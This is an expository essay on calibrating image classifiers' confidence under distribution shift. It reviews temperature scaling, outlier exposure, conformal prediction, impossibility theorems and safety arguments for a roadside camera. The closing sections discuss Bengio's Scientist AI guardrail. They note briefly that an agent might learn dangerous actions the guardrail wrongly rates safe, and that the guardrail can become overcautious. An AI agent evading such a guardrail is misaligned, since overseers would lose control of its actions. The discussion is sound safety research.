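If a temperature fitted to clean pictures fails under shift, an obvious remedy is to fit it to shifted ones. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) did this with Gaussian noise in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*. They made ten versions of the held-out pictures, choosing the noise levels so that the network's accuracy fell in equal steps from normal to random guessing, and fitted the correction to all ten together.

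They applied this to temperature scaling and several other methods, including *isotonic regression*. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed near that level, while ensuring that a higher original confidence never gets a lower corrected one. It can therefore correct high and low confidence by different amounts, which a single temperature can't do freely. The CIFAR-10 tests rotated, moved, sheared or zoomed the pictures, and the ImageNet tests used corruptions from ImageNet-C and its validation set. These are some of the calibration errors, in percentage points.

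| Network | No correction | Temperature, clean | Temperature, noisy | Isotonic, clean | Isotonic, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 17.6 | 4.9 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 8.8 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 13.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 5.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| MobileNetv2, ImageNet | 6.3 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 18.1 | 4.6 |

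Fitting to noise improved isotonic regression for all 11 networks in the study and temperature scaling for nine of them. For VGG19 on ImageNet, however, the temperature fitted to noise gave twice the error of the one fitted to clean data and was worse than no correction. That network's confidence was already close to its accuracy under shift, so the new temperature probably lowered its confidence too far.

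The ImageNet tests left out Gaussian noise but included shot, impulse and speckle noise, and Rusak and colleagues had found that training on one of these kinds of noise carries over strongly to the others. But the shifts in the CIFAR-10 tests look nothing like noise, and some of the improvements there were large. This may be partly because the shifts, though different in kind, had similar strengths. Tomani and colleagues increased the noise until the network's accuracy fell to chance, and did the same with rotations and shears. A correction fitted to that range of accuracy has a good chance of suiting another shift that covers the same range. In use, nobody knows what share of pictures will be badly degraded. On clean ImageNet pictures, the noise-fitted temperatures did much worse than ordinary temperatures, with errors similar to those of uncorrected networks. Isotonic regression largely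 avoided this loss.

### A temperature that fits noise but not fog

A small invented example shows how a temperature can be right for one shift and wrong for others. A network has two classes, bus and bicycle, and its confidence depends on the gap between their scores:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ T)).

With T = 1 there is no correction. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every picture under a given shift has the same gap.

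| Pictures | Gap | Confidence at T = 1 | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 3 | 95% | 73% | 73% |
| Foggy | 2 | 88% | 88% | 66% |
| Mud on the lens | 3 | 95% | 60% | 73% |

On noisy pictures the network is overconfident by 22 points, and a temperature of 3 corrects this exactly. In fog the network is already calibrated without any correction, because its score gap shrinks along with its accuracy. The same temperature makes it underconfident by 22 points, so it would hand over many pictures it could have labelled correctly. With mud on the lens, the correction reduces the overconfidence only to 13 points. A temperature of about 7.4 would be right for mud, but the developer would need labelled pictures taken through mud to find this out.

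### Choosing a temperature from the new pictures

Developers usually have pictures from the new setting before they have labels for them. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, used these pictures to choose the temperature. They pixelated a labelled calibration set at five strengths, kept a clean copy, and fitted a separate temperature to each of the six sets. For a batch of new pictures, they computed the network's average confidence and used the temperature from the calibration set with the closest average confidence. A simpler version ignores the new pictures and fits one temperature to all six sets together.

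The table gives the ECE on three tests. For ImageNetV2, it shows the version with the largest uncorrected error. Office-Home contains household and office objects in artistic images, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Its figures are averages over 12 pairs of training and test styles.

| Correction | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 22.3% | 14.0% |
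| Temperature from clean pictures | 4.8% | 16.1% | 13.9% |
| One temperature from all six sets | 4.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Temperature chosen using the new pictures | 4.4% | 10.7% | 14.3% |

On sketches, a temperature fitted partly to pixelated photographs was hardly better than an ordinary one, whereas choosing the temperature from the sketches themselves cut the error by a third. On Office-Home, the same procedure was slightly worse than no correction.

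The procedure assumes that two sets with the same average confidence have about the same accuracy. In the invented example, noise and mud give the same uncorrected confidence, so the procedure would use the noise temperature for mud. If a network is as confident on new pictures as on familiar ones, the procedure cannot detect the change. This seems to have happened on Office-Home when the network was trained on artistic images and tested on clip art. The error was 28.08%, the same as with ordinary temperature scaling, which suggests that the procedure picked the clean calibration set.

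Salvador and colleagues tried corruptions other than pixelation for the calibration sets, and the choice made little difference on average. They tested this only on other corruptions from the same benchmark family, so it provides little evidence about sketches or clip art. Their procedure also needs a batch of pictures that share the same shift. A random sample of 100 worked about as well as the full set. A roadside camera could collect that many during a long fog, but not in time to calibrate the prediction for the first foggy picture.

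### Exposure to unrelated pictures

*Outlier exposure* takes its name from the title of a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich. The idea is to train a classifier to be uncertain about pictures that belong to none of its classes. In the usual form for classifiers, training minimises

ordinary loss on labelled pictures + λ × average over outliers of [−(log p₁ + … + log p_K) ÷ K],

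where p₁ to p_K are the probabilities that the network gives to its K classes. The second term is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. With two classes, it is 0.69 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, and 1.20 for 90% and 10%.

The training outliers must differ from the test outliers, or a good result may only mean that the network has learned to recognise one particular set. Ovadia and colleagues' comparison excludes methods that rely on a known set of outliers, partly because it may be unfair to compare them with methods that lack one.

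Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested a related method that leaves the network unchanged. They added pictures of textures to the clean pictures used to fit temperature scaling and other corrections. The textures were unrelated to the study's eight tasks, four of which were medical. The study covered 420 networks and realistic shifts, such as a different scanner for mammograms, a different stain for tissue slides or a different location for wildlife cameras.

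For single networks, corrections that included the textures gave the best calibration under shift on every task. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for calibration under shift. The same textures helped with X-rays and with photographs of animals, which is good evidence against teaching to the test. However, the researchers chose one setting, the proportion of about one texture picture for every ten calibration pictures, after examining its effect on both familiar and shifted test sets.

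The improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar pictures, as one would expect if the textures mainly raised the temperature and made the network less confident about everything. Most networks are overconfident under shift, so lowering confidence everywhere tends to help whatever the shift is, but it doesn't help a user tell a familiar picture from a strange one.

Ensembles of three networks gave the opposite result. Adding textures often worsened their calibration under shift, though they were better calibrated than single networks whatever the correction. Averaging already lowers an ensemble's confidence when its members disagree, and a higher temperature may lower it too far. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network and then averaging worked best.

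Roschewitz and colleagues also tested ways to limit confidence during training. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to about 95% and spreads the rest over all the classes. Entropy regularisation rewards the network for spreading out its probabilities. Without any correction after training, using both together gave the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and halved it on two of them. Neither technique was as consistent alone. Networks that started from large pretrained models were even better calibrated, although the pretraining data may have included similar pictures.

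### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 image encoders, programs that turn a picture into a list of features. Most were networks pretrained either on satellite and aerial images or on ordinary photographs. The researchers left the encoders unchanged, trained a simple classifier on their features, and added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

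On clean images, encoders pretrained on satellite images and those pretrained on ordinary photographs were about equally accurate, with calibration errors of 0.03 to 0.04. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy over the 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and calibration error rose to 0.400 for the satellite-trained encoders and 0.241 for the photograph-trained ones. Temperature scaling slightly increased both errors, to 0.403 and 0.251.

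The researchers fitted each temperature once, on 400 clean images, because they assumed that developers would have no cloudy images at that stage. The classifiers were already nearly calibrated on clean images, so the temperature had little to correct. The result confirms Ovadia and colleagues' finding on a new kind of image, but the experiment didn't test temperatures fitted to shifted images.

The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images also barely predicted their ranking under cloud. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, so they agreed on the order of about 54% of encoder pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points.

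Handing a classifier's uncertain predictions to a person helps only if its wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than its right ones. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by removing the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. On clean images, this raised accuracy on the rest. As the corruption became severe, the gain fell to about zero, and for the most overconfident encoders, removing these predictions slightly lowered accuracy. A better temperature would help little, since temperature rescales confidence without adding information about which answers are wrong.

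The study also suggests that invariance can make this problem worse. It compared each encoder's features on clean and corrupted images using a similarity score, which is 1 when the overall arrangement of the images is the same in both. The score averaged 0.82 for satellite-trained encoders and 0.61 for those trained on ordinary photographs. Although the satellite-trained encoders' features changed less, these encoders were no more accurate under corruption and were more overconfident. If an image loses the information needed to label it but its features stay the same, the classifier gets the same input and remains just as confident. The evidence is only a correlation across a small number of encoders, which also differed in size and design. One satellite-trained encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident.

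This matters for robustness training, which also aims to keep a network's output stable. AugMix's consistency penalty, for example, discourages a drop in confidence on altered pictures. That is right when the object is still recognisable, but a developer would want confidence to drop when a corruption hides the object.

### Assuming that shifts change fine detail

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as "target-agnostic", meaning it needs no pictures from the setting where the network will be used. It still assumes that shifts in that setting mainly change fine detail. From epoch 200 of 350, training removes fine detail from a random share of the pictures. The program splits each picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, rounds the strength of each pattern and rebuilds the picture. Coarser rounding removes more detail.

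The filtering tends to make the network underconfident on clean pictures, so a second step protects its calibration there. At each update, the program computes two gradients: g for the main training loss, and c for the calibration error on unfiltered pictures. If g · c is negative, a step that lowers the main loss would raise the calibration error. The program then replaces g with

g − (g · c ÷ ‖c‖²) c,

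which removes the conflicting part. For instance, if g is (3, −1) and c is (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (3, 0).

The researchers tested each part separately. These are the calibration errors under shift:

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient correction only | 18.6% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Filtering only | 9.8% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Both | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.6% |

Adding the filter to the gradient correction cut the error by more than half on all three tests, so the filter's benefit extends beyond synthetic corruptions. The method did less well in some other comparisons. When networks were tested on an Office-Home style left out of training, the calibration error was still 20.4%, against 36.5% for ordinary training. With one transformer network, ViT-Small, the loss function the method builds on did slightly better without the additions on both CIFAR-10-C and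 Camelyon17.

The CIFAR-10-C results are weaker evidence about unknown shifts than they appear. The filter uses JPEG's rounding tables, and JPEG compression is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Filtering also removes fine detail, as blur does. The researchers compared six options for the starting point and chose epoch 200 partly by calibration error on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, so the benchmarks influenced the method. The assumption about fine detail is also false for some corruptions, since Yin and colleagues had found that fog and loss of contrast mainly change coarse structure. An average over all 15 corruptions can't show whether calibration improved on those two. A fairer test would report them separately and add new corruptions that change only coarse structure.

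Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, make no assumption about shifts. They observed that calibration error is lowest early in training, and later training makes a network more confident with little gain in accuracy. Their method keeps a copy of the early network and penalises the final one when its predictions differ from the copy's. This addresses a general cause of overconfidence, but better calibration on familiar data would not by itself show that the method works under shift.

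### Letting the new input widen the uncertainty

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make the uncertainty depend directly on the picture that the network has to label. They start from a Bayesian network, which averages the predictions of many possible settings of its weights, θ. Each setting counts according to its probability given the training data D:

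p(y* | x*, D) = average of p(y* | x*, θ) over θ drawn from p(θ | D).

Here x* is the new picture and y* is its label. However strange the new picture is, it has no effect on p(θ | D). Slavutsky and Blei replace p(θ | D) with p(θ | x*, D), so the new picture changes which weights count as plausible even when its label is unknown.

They do this through the *prior*, the probability the model gives each setting θ of the weights before it takes the labels into account. With two classes, the new picture changes the prior for θ by a factor of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "bus" that θ gives for this picture. The factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%, so the prior favours weights that give a probability near 50%. If the new picture resembles the training pictures, their labels easily outweigh this factor. Otherwise, the labels provide little information about the new picture,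 and the prediction stays uncertain.

The logarithm of this factor is log p + log(1 − p). Outlier exposure uses the same expression, scaled and with the opposite sign, on pictures a developer collected in advance, whereas Slavutsky and Blei apply it to any incoming picture.

They also explain why distance from the training data is not enough to judge uncertainty. Suppose a single measurement separates two classes, and the training examples all lie close to the boundary between them. The model can then locate the boundary and label distant examples correctly. If the training examples instead all lie at the two extremes, the boundary could be anywhere between them, so predictions in the middle are unreliable. Uncertainty therefore depends on whether labeling the new example requires information that the training data didn't provide.

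Slavutsky and Blei train a second network that takes a new picture and produces a suitable distribution over the weights. They train it on shifted data, which they create by drawing many small random samples from the training set. By chance, one sample may contain mostly pictures taken at dusk and another mostly large buses. They prove that such samples include distributions that can approximate unseen shifts, and they report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on simulated and real data. But resampling only changes how common each kind of training picture is, so if the training set has no foggy pictures, no sample will have any.

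The method also applies uncertainty only to the weights of the final layer, which receives each picture as features that an earlier network has learned from the training data. If fog changes those features, the foggy picture counts as new and the uncertainty can grow. But if the earlier network gives a foggy bicycle the same features as a clear bus, the final layer will label both "bus" with the same confidence.

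## Can success on anticipated shifts support a safety argument about unanticipated ones?

Suppose the developers of a roadside camera have tested its confidence estimates on every shift they could think of, and the estimates passed. They now want a road authority to act on them. For this they need a *safety argument*, a structured, evidence-based case that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The simplest version has three steps:

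1. The model's confidence was calibrated on every shift the developers tested.
2. Therefore it is calibrated on the shifts they did not test.
3. Therefore the authority can safely rely on it.

Step 2 follows from step 1 only if we also assume that the untested shifts that occur in use resemble the tested ones in whatever makes the model's confidence right or wrong. The calibration experiments do not support this as a general assumption, because corrections that worked for one shift often failed for another.

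Step 3 has a gap too, because a perfectly calibrated confidence of 99% still means one wrong answer in a hundred. The authority can close that gap by deciding how many errors it will accept. The resemblance premise is harder to support, because the developers have no data on the conditions it covers.

### Two worlds with the same test record

Imagine the camera's model distinguishes buses from lorries. Its developers tested it on clear, noisy and foggy pictures, but not on pictures of dust storms. In a storm, large vehicles appear as brown boxes, and the model labels these boxes "bus" with 90% confidence. In world A, buses run as usual during storms, and 90% of the boxes are buses. In world B, the bus company suspends service when dust is forecast, so 20% are buses.

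| Condition | Model's confidence | Accuracy in world A | Accuracy in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Noise | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fog | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Dust (untested) | 90% | 90% | 20% |

The training pictures and test results are the same in both worlds, so the developers end up with the same model. It is perfectly calibrated on dust in world A and overconfident by 70 points in world B. The developers could not find out which world they are in by running more tests on noise and fog. Dusty pictures without labels would not help either, because the boxes look the same in both worlds.

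A better method for estimating uncertainty cannot solve this. Any method that works from the same data and picture gives the same answer in both worlds, so it cannot be calibrated in both. A confidence of 55% in "bus" would limit the error to 35 points in either world but still be wrong in both.

### Fifteen passes out of fifteen

The developers might try to support the resemblance premise with statistics. Suppose the corruption types in their benchmark are a random sample of all the types that could occur, and let p be the share of all types on which the model is badly calibrated. The chance that 15 random types all pass is

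(1 − p)¹⁵.

This chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. A perfect record on 15 types therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 18%. The developers would need 59 types without a failure to lower this limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

Even the 18% limit is too favourable, because ImageNet-C's corruptions are not random draws, several overlap, and developers have tuned their methods to them for years. If the 15 types were only as informative as four independent draws, one for each family, the limit would rise to 53%.

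The calculation also counts every type equally, even though a failure in low sun matters to the road authority every clear evening and a failure on checkerboard patterns may never matter. So the authority could not tell from the share of failing types how often the camera will be wrong.

### What the impossibility results rule out

The two worlds are a small example of a general problem in *domain adaptation*, where a learner has labelled examples from one setting and must do well in another. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that also has unlabelled examples from the new setting. They examined three assumptions that might make success possible:

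- the inputs in the two settings have similar distributions;
- some classifier available to the learner has a low error in both settings;
- the shift is a covariate shift, so the probability of each label given the input stays the same.

They proved that if either of the first two assumptions fails, no algorithm without labels from the new setting is guaranteed to succeed, even if the other two assumptions hold. The camera example satisfies the third assumption because, within each world, a storm makes dusty pictures more common without changing the chance that a given picture shows a bus. But dusty pictures are nothing like the training pictures, so the first assumption fails.

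A popular remedy is to give more weight to training examples that look like the new inputs. Ben David and colleagues constructed pairs of tasks that a learner cannot distinguish using its data, in which this reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other. Their theorems concern classification errors, not calibration, but as in the camera example, the failure occurs because the data fit two possible situations that require different answers.

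Stronger assumptions do not necessarily make the problem manageable. Two years later, Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even when a simple rule labels the new setting perfectly and the two settings are closely related, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found cases where most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new setting, which are easy to collect. A developer preparing for an unanticipated shift has no unlabelled examples from the new setting either.

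Another idea is to train a detector to reject unfamiliar pictures instead of calibrating the model for them. In *PAC learning* theory, short for "probably approximately correct", a task is learnable if enough examples make a low error very likely. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) applies this definition to detecting inputs from classes that are absent from the training data, and proves that under several sets of conditions no algorithm can learn to do it. A detector trained only on familiar pictures would have to work for every kind of unfamiliar one, including those that look almost familiar.

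Some of those conditions may not hold in practice, and the same paper gives others under which detection is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reversed several of the negative results by weakening the definition of learnability. Roughly, the weaker definition lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case, instead of requiring one number that is enough for every case. But a developer who does not know which case applies also does not know whether the training set is large enough.

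These theorems show that a guarantee for a new setting needs an assumption about that setting, and that test results from the old setting cannot replace that assumption. They do not show that a particular camera will fail in dust, because they cover worst cases, and real photographs have far more regularity than the theorems assume.

### Guarantees that assume a set of shifts

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and this guarantee doesn't assume that the model is accurate. The developer takes 99 labelled pictures that the model was not trained on and gives each a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set for a new picture contains every label with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 30%.

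This works because the new picture's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling among the lowest 90. That is true only if the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99. The guarantee is also an average over all pictures. If one picture in ten is foggy, the set could miss the right label on every foggy picture and still include it 90% of the time overall. A dusty picture given 90% for "bus" and 10% for "lorry" gets the set {bus}, which is right only 20% of the time in world B.

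Ryan Tibshirani and co-authors extended the method to covariate shift in 2019. They weight each calibration picture by how much more common such pictures are in the new setting:

weight(x) = probability of x in the new setting ÷ probability of x in the old setting.

If 5% of the calibration pictures are foggy but 50% of the pictures in use will be, each foggy calibration picture counts 10 times and each clear one about half a time. The guarantee then holds for the foggier setting, provided the developer knows the weights. But if the calibration set has no dusty pictures, no weighting can make up for their absence.

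Maxime Cauchois and co-authors (2020) offer a guarantee that does not require knowing the new distribution. The developer chooses a distance, and the guarantee covers every distribution of scores within that distance of the old one. One possible measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If it is at most 5 percentage points, the chance of including the right label can fall by at most 5 points, so a developer who aims for 95% keeps at least 90%. Cauchois and co-authors also propose ways to use the available data to estimate a suitable distance. These estimates assume that future variation will resemble past variation, which is a more precise form of the resemblance premise.

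A result from 2026 states exactly what calibration needs under covariate shift. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, showed that a given confidence means the same in two settings if and only if

average of P(y | x) over old inputs with confidence s = average of P(y | x) over new inputs with confidence s.

Among pictures that receive 90% confidence for "bus", for example, the average true probability of a bus must be the same before and after the shift. The inputs can change a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, the true probability and the model's confidence both depend only on an input's distance from zero, so moving the centre of the inputs from −0.5 to 0.5 leaves the calibration error unchanged.

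Dong and colleagues turned the condition into a training loss. The loss uses unlabelled inputs from the new setting and estimates P(y | x) with an extra output layer trained on the old labels. They trained a small network on two sets of digits and tested it on SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers. The calibration error fell from 61.9% to 21.5%, while most rival methods stayed above 50%. Calibrating with labels from the new setting brought the error down to 1.0%, so most of the remaining error came from not having those labels.

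They assume that P(y | x) does not change and state that shifts in which it does are outside the method's scope. The camera example meets this assumption in both worlds, but their condition holds only in world A. The loss could not reveal the difference, because the unlabelled dusty pictures are identical and the extra layer has no dusty labels to learn from. The theorem is still useful in a safety argument, because it replaces a vague hope of resemblance with an equation that we can test with a few labelled pictures from the new setting.

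### How safety engineers treat unknown hazards

Safety engineers have long worked with systems that they cannot test in every condition, and they begin by narrowing the safety claim. A vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The makers argue for safety only within that domain and have to ensure that the vehicle stops or hands over control when it leaves the domain.

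Even inside the domain, some conditions will surprise the designers. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera misreads a scene. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Nothing more to do | Redesign, restrict use, test again |
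| Unknown | No harm results | Search for them and show that few remain |

Tests on anticipated shifts cover known scenarios. The standard requires separate evidence for unknown hazardous scenarios, which developers gather by driving long distances on public roads, testing random combinations of conditions and monitoring vehicles after release. They aim to move scenarios from unknown to known and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, without having to claim that it is zero.

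Road driving supports a safety argument about unanticipated shifts better than a list of corruptions does. If a fleet covers n kilometres without a hazardous event, the true rate is below about 3/n per kilometre at 95% confidence, so three million kilometres without an event support a limit of one per million. The arithmetic is the same as for the 15 corruptions, but the sample comes from actual use, so it includes conditions that no one thought to list, each as often as it occurs. The sample still misses a dust storm that comes once in ten years, and the limit applies only as long as the roads, the weather and the software stay much the same.

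### Uncertainty from rival hypotheses

Some researchers think that developers should not rehearse shifts at all. On their view, a model should be uncertain about dust because several theories of the world fit its data and disagree about dust. The data turn each theory's prior probability into a posterior one. The pictures from clear, noisy and foggy days are equally likely in worlds A and B, so they leave the balance between the two theories where it was. If the prior gives each theory 50%, the predicted chance that a brown box is a bus is

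0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%.

The model was never trained on dust, yet it is much less confident than the ordinary network. One theory can also cover many shifts. A model that includes the idea "bad weather changes the traffic" will become less confident in dust, snow and floods without being trained on any of them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors propose *Scientist AI*, a system that only explains and predicts, because they worry about AI agents that pursue their own goals. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the harm from an agent's planned action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail has to work in situations its developers never tested, so it depends on good uncertainty estimates under unanticipated shift.

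Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, had already worked out bounds for such a guardrail. They illustrate the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. If the member with the true theory is in the minority, a vote can underestimate the danger. The highest estimate from any member can't be too low, because one member holds the true theory, but it may come from someone with an absurd theory. The bound is therefore the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible. To find these, the method ranks theories by posterior probability and includes a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The following invented case uses α = 0.1.

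| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Needed for admission | Admitted | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 6% | Yes | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 85% | 8.5% | Yes | 2% |
| 3 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | Yes | 30% |
| 4 | 4% | 99% | 9.9% | No | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 10% | No | 90% |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is 7%. A guardrail that blocks actions with predictions above 10% would allow this action if it used the average but block it if it used the cautious bound of 30%.

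Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious bound is never below the true chance of harm in any context, even if the data change over time. Unlike conformal prediction, the result does not limit how much a new situation may differ from the old ones.

But the true theory must be on the list and have a reasonable prior, so the developers still have to think of the right hypothesis in advance. If the developers of the camera never considered that buses might stop running, that theory has a prior of zero, no amount of data can raise it, and the model gives brown boxes the same 90% as the ordinary network. Even with a prior of 1%, the prediction only falls to about 89%.

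If the true theory is missing, and the observations are independent and come from one fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories closest to the truth instead of spreading out to reflect that something is wrong. Closeness is measured on the kind of data the model has observed, so a theory the posterior favors can be excellent on clear and foggy days and badly wrong in dust.

A longer list of theories makes the bound weaker. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00000005. The list of plausible theories then becomes so long that at least one of them will predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues saw this in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten slot machines. A reward above a fixed limit counted as an explosion, and the agent began with equal belief in 1,024 possible settings of the machines.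 When α was small, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At those values of α, its estimate was usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion.

The true setting was always among the 1,024, so the game does not test what happens when it is left out. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, along with the amount of computation needed to calculate posteriors and the errors of the neural networks that would have to approximate them. An agent might even learn to find dangerous actions that the approximation wrongly rates as safe.

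### Scientist AI in 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest form of the proposal, a formal safety case from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads. It describes a predictor that estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. Its training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the chance of harm by more than a set amount.

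The paper deals with missing hypotheses by including every causal model that someone could write in language, mathematics or code, and assigning higher priors to those with shorter descriptions. A correct model then almost certainly has a prior above zero, but that prior can be very small. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a model that takes just 20 bits to describe has a prior of about one in a million, and a realistic model of traffic would take far more bits. With a prior that small, the 2024 bound would be too cautious to use.

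Bengio and colleagues explicitly require that, for every future variable, some past variable follows the same causal mechanism. They defend this by appealing to the constancy of natural laws, which is reasonable for the way dust scatters light. But a model that computers can handle will also rely on regularities such as bus timetables, which bus companies change.

Another assumption is that, as training goes on, the predictor's answers come close to the posterior on nearly all the questions it receives in use. The proof that the predictor will rarely be confident where the posterior is not follows directly from this assumption. But distribution shift puts the assumption itself in doubt, because a neural network may not stay accurate on the questions it receives in deployment. The paper itself describes a network's quick answers as potentially "brittle out of distribution".

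The design has an advantage here over ordinary training. The posterior has a definite value for any question, including questions about dust storms that no one has photographed, so training can penalise inconsistent answers to them without labels. A person or program still has to choose the questions, and the paper requires training to give a minimum weight to those relevant to safety. This brings back the problem of anticipation, although writing a question about a dust storm is much easier than collecting labelled pictures of one.

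Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that exact Bayesian inference is impossible by saying that their accuracy claims hold in the limit, given enough data and computation. Short of that limit, they recommend safety margins. If the approximation is known to be within 5 percentage points, the guardrail can treat an estimated risk of 8% as 13%. But the margin must also hold on unfamiliar questions, and they leave measuring the approximation error to future work.

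Its main theorem addresses a different danger by bounding the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors combine over many answers to cause serious harm. Such predictors should be rare because they need many coordinated mistakes, which nothing in the training rewards. The theorem does not cover a single honest mistake about a brown box. The paper also measures safety by what the posterior predicts, not by what is true, and leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, likewise says the case rests on assumptions and excludes "one-off honest mistakes".

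So the proposal cannot yet supply the missing premise. It still improves on a record of passed tests, because its assumptions are explicit and it gives a reason why a model would be uncertain about things it has never encountered. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

### Restriction, monitoring, abstention and broader tests

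The road authority can avoid the dust problem by not using the camera in dust. This is the most dependable of the partial remedies because it limits the safety claim to conditions that the developers have tested. The authority then needs a way to detect when those conditions end, preferably one that does not depend on the camera's own confidence. A separate visibility sensor would detect a dust storm in both worlds, but it would miss other changes, such as the bus company replacing its fleet with vehicles that look like lorries.

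Monitoring can find such changes, because it takes only a few labels to tell the two worlds apart. If staff check five dusty pictures by hand, the chance that the model got at least four right is about 92% in world A and less than 1% in world B. Smaller faults take longer to find. Staff would need to check a few hundred pictures to detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85%. The camera keeps making mistakes until they find the fault, which is tolerable for a traffic count but not for emergency braking.

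Abstaining when confidence is low does not help in world B, where the model is 90% confident in dust. A detector of unfamiliar pictures could catch the brown boxes, within the limits Fang describes. Abstaining must also be safe, as it is for a traffic counter that can leave a gap in its records. The 2026 Scientist AI paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and says cases where abstention carries its own risk need separate analysis. A car at full speed is one such case, because it still has to do something when its model abstains.

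Of these remedies, only broader testing adds evidence about untested shifts before deployment. It works best with hidden tests, but even a model that passes on 59 randomly drawn types of shift could still fail on up to 5% of types. New tests are therefore more useful for finding a model's failures than for certifying it.

Together these measures allow a different safety argument from the one at the start:

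1. The model's confidence was calibrated in the conditions the developers tested, including real fog.
2. The authority uses the camera only in those conditions, and a separate sensor switches it off when visibility or weather goes outside them.
3. Staff label a sample of pictures every week and withdraw the camera if its accuracy falls below its confidence.
4. The mistakes it could make before they notice would cause only minor harm.
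5. Therefore the authority can rely on it in those conditions.

The authority can check most of this itself. The weakest point is the sensor, which detects only the kinds of change its designers anticipated. Under the fourth premise, a change the sensor misses does limited damage, so the argument suits a camera that counts traffic much better than one that steers a car.
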